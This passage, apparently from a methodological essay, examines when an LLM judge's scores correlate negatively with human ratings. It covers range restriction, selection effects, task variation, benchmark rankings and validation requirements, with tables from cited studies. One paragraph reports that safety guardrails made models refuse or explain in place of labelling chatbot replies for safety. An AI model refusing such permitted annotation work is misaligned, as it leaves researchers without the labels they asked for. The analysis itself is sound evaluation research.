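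Adding easy items raises the correlation. When Landesberg included answers from a deliberately unhelpful model, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) chose 300 samples for human rating from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores, and warns that the wider range inflates the agreement figures. A researcher needs a random sample to estimate a judge's correlation on the usual mix of items.

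Teams often have people rate only the outputs a judge has already selected, because those are the ones they publish. If the judge's scores and the human ratings have a linear relation, this selection only weakens the correlation. But a judge's scores can be backwards at the top of the scale and correct elsewhere, as in the earlier example. If people rate only its 4s and 5s, the correlation is negative, and reversing the whole scale would ruin the judge's ability to reject bad answers.

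Some older evidence suggests that judges do worse near the top of the quality range. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that the correlations between ChatGPT's scores and human ratings were much lower, and inconsistent, for summarizers that people rated above 4.7 than for those rated below 3.5. Range restriction may again explain part of the drop, since ratings above 4.7 can't vary much if the scale ends at 5.

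Selecting answers based on both the judge's and people's opinions can reverse the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. This can happen if a team publishes answers that either the judge or a human editor approves, and people who share the editor's taste later rate the published answers.

| | Editor approves | Editor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 40 | 10 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 40 (never published) |

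Over all 100 answers, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the editor's is +0.60. Among the 60 published answers, it is −0.20, because an answer the judge rejected could be published only if the editor liked it. Rating more published answers would not correct the sign, because it would only estimate the correlation among published answers more precisely.

### Variation across tasks, criteria and systems

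The relation between a judge's scores and human ratings can also differ from one kind of item to another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models, all now old, with human annotations in 20 datasets. GPT-4o, the best on average, had rank correlations from 0.17 for one set of Chinese-to-English translations to 0.82 for the quality of reasoning about math problems. Every model followed the ratings of non-experts more closely than those of experts, and did better on text written by people than on text written by models, which is what most LLM judges rate.

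The size of these correlations varied much more than their sign. Bavaresco and colleagues report 90 average rank correlations on graded scales for the six models that nearly always gave a valid answer, and only one is negative, at −0.02. Each average covers up to six criteria, so the correlations for some single criteria could be negative.

Tiwari breaks down the two small judges' correlations by type of question, with 60 answers in each.

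| Question type | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

For LLaMA, Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.74 for the correlation with human ratings on factual questions, and −0.23 to +0.28 on math. The true intervals are probably wider, because the 60 answers include three for each of 20 questions. Someone who validated LLaMA only on math could easily have found a negative correlation, reversed the scale and then used the reversed scale on factual questions, where the original scores tended to rise with the human ratings.

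The closeness of the systems matters at least as much. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, compared the rankings from eight automatic evaluators with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from human votes. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, apart from ties. They then recomputed it using only pairs of models whose scores from the evaluator were close. Four of the eight show the range of results:

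| Evaluator | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 2 points | Under 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.08 | −0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 | −0.14 | −0.62 |

Papers that use AlpacaEval typically report improvements of about two points. When scores are that close, the length-controlled version orders only about 60% of pairs the way people do, compared with 93% of all pairs.

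The negative values in the last column may not mean much. MixEval-Hard's −0.60, for example, is the value an evaluator would get by ranking only one of five pairs correctly. But a researcher who tested AlpacaEval 1.0 on nearly equal models would see a clearly negative correlation and might reverse the scores, which would change the evaluator's correlation over all models from 0.58 to −0.58.

### The search for a negative correlation that repeats

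The defenders' argument depends on judges being reliably wrong, so the best evidence for it would be a negative correlation that recurs on new items. Such results seem rare. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues contains none, and the five further judges that Landesberg tested all had positive correlations, both overall and within prompts. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), on software engineering, found that some judging methods correlated negatively with human scores for code summaries. Even the highest correlation on that task barely reached 0.30, so the negative ones could come from weak judges and chance.

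The closest thing to a repeated negative result comes from Bavaresco and colleagues, who had six models label three versions of DICES, a group of datasets in which people judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Of the 18 kappas, 17 were negative. GPT-4o had the lowest kappa on every version, between −0.20 and −0.24. The largest version has 990 items, which gives a standard error of about 0.03, so chance can't explain a value like −0.24.

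Bavaresco and colleagues partly attribute the negative kappas to the models' safety guardrails, which made many models refuse or explain instead of giving a label. They replaced invalid replies with random labels, but that would pull kappa toward zero, not below it. The models also did not reverse their judgments on harmful text in general. On ToxicChat, where the task is to identify toxic prompts and attempts to bypass safety rules, the same six models had average kappas from 0.28 to 0.49.

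A swapped label would fit the pattern better. It would make the strongest judge look the worst, and GPT-4o's kappas are almost as far below zero as a typical human rater's are above it (0.27 and 0.32 on the two crowdsourced versions). The original annotation instructions for DICES were unavailable, so the researchers had to write their own prompt, and its labels may not match the dataset's. This is a guess, but comparing the prompt with the label coding would show whether the negative kappas come from swapped labels rather than from the judges' ratings.

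Ravideshik and Kejriwal also report a reversal in many conditions, measured against known correct answers instead of human ratings. When the prompt showed the system's decision, the AUC for separating right decisions from wrong ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, and on two of the three datasets it never exceeded 0.53. When the prompt left out the decision and the model had to make its own, the AUC was often above 0.9. A reversal chosen under the first prompt would be badly wrong under the second, though the two prompts also set different tasks.

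Coding may also explain part of this. Most of the non-matching pairs were random, so the system was nearly always right when it decided that they didn't match. A good judge should therefore score those decisions higher than the system's claimed matches, some of which were wrong. But Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat higher scores for non-matches as the sign of a biased judge.

No published study seems to have found an LLM judge whose scores had a strong negative correlation with human ratings, ruled out a coding mismatch, and confirmed the sign on new items. Such judges may exist, since researchers may have dropped them without reporting them. But a researcher who finds a strong negative correlation should suspect a problem with the sample or the script before concluding that the judge is reliably wrong.

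### What has to come with the correlation

A negative correlation helps in deciding whether to reverse the judge's scores only if it comes with a confidence interval. The earlier example, a correlation of −0.35 from 40 ratings, has a 95% interval from −0.60 to −0.04, so the sign is probably right for similar items, but the judge's scores might be almost unrelated to the human ratings. If several answers share a prompt, the interval should be computed by resampling prompts rather than individual answers.

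The researcher also has to measure the correlation in a way that matches how they will use the scores. They need the correlation among answers to the same prompt if they are choosing answers, and the correlation across systems if they are ranking systems, which should be about as close in quality as those they plan to compare.

Agreement among the human raters shows how much noise in their ratings could have weakened the correlation. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, the observed correlation is roughly the judge's correlation with perfectly reliable ratings multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. In the interview study, a single person's rating had a reliability of about 0.5, and the average of three had a reliability of about 0.75. A correlation of −0.3 with perfectly reliable ratings would shrink to −0.21 with single ratings, and detecting its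 sign would take about 140 ratings instead of 68.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found higher correlations between judges and people on criteria where the people agreed more with one another. But noise in the human ratings doesn't explain every low correlation. Tiwari's nine raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so the low correlations in that study come from the judges. The measure of agreement should also correct for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, criticize the common practice of counting exact matches, which overstates how well a judge tells items apart. Low agreement among human raters may also mean that several ratings are defensible, in which case adding raters won't produce a single right answer.

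Finally, to find out whether a reversal will hold for new prompts or systems, the researcher has to test it on prompts and systems that played no part in choosing the sign. Splitting the ratings at random guards against a chance result, but both parts come from the same batch and share its peculiarities. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge that scores answers only by whether they contain an apology would agree with people on any random part of that dataset and fail on answers without apologies.

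With 60 new ratings, a one-sided 5% test would detect a true correlation of −0.35 about 87% of the time. But a correlation that looked strong enough to prompt a reversal is likely to be exaggerated, and if the true value is −0.2, the test would detect it only 45% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 154 new ratings, and writing a better prompt may be less work than collecting them.
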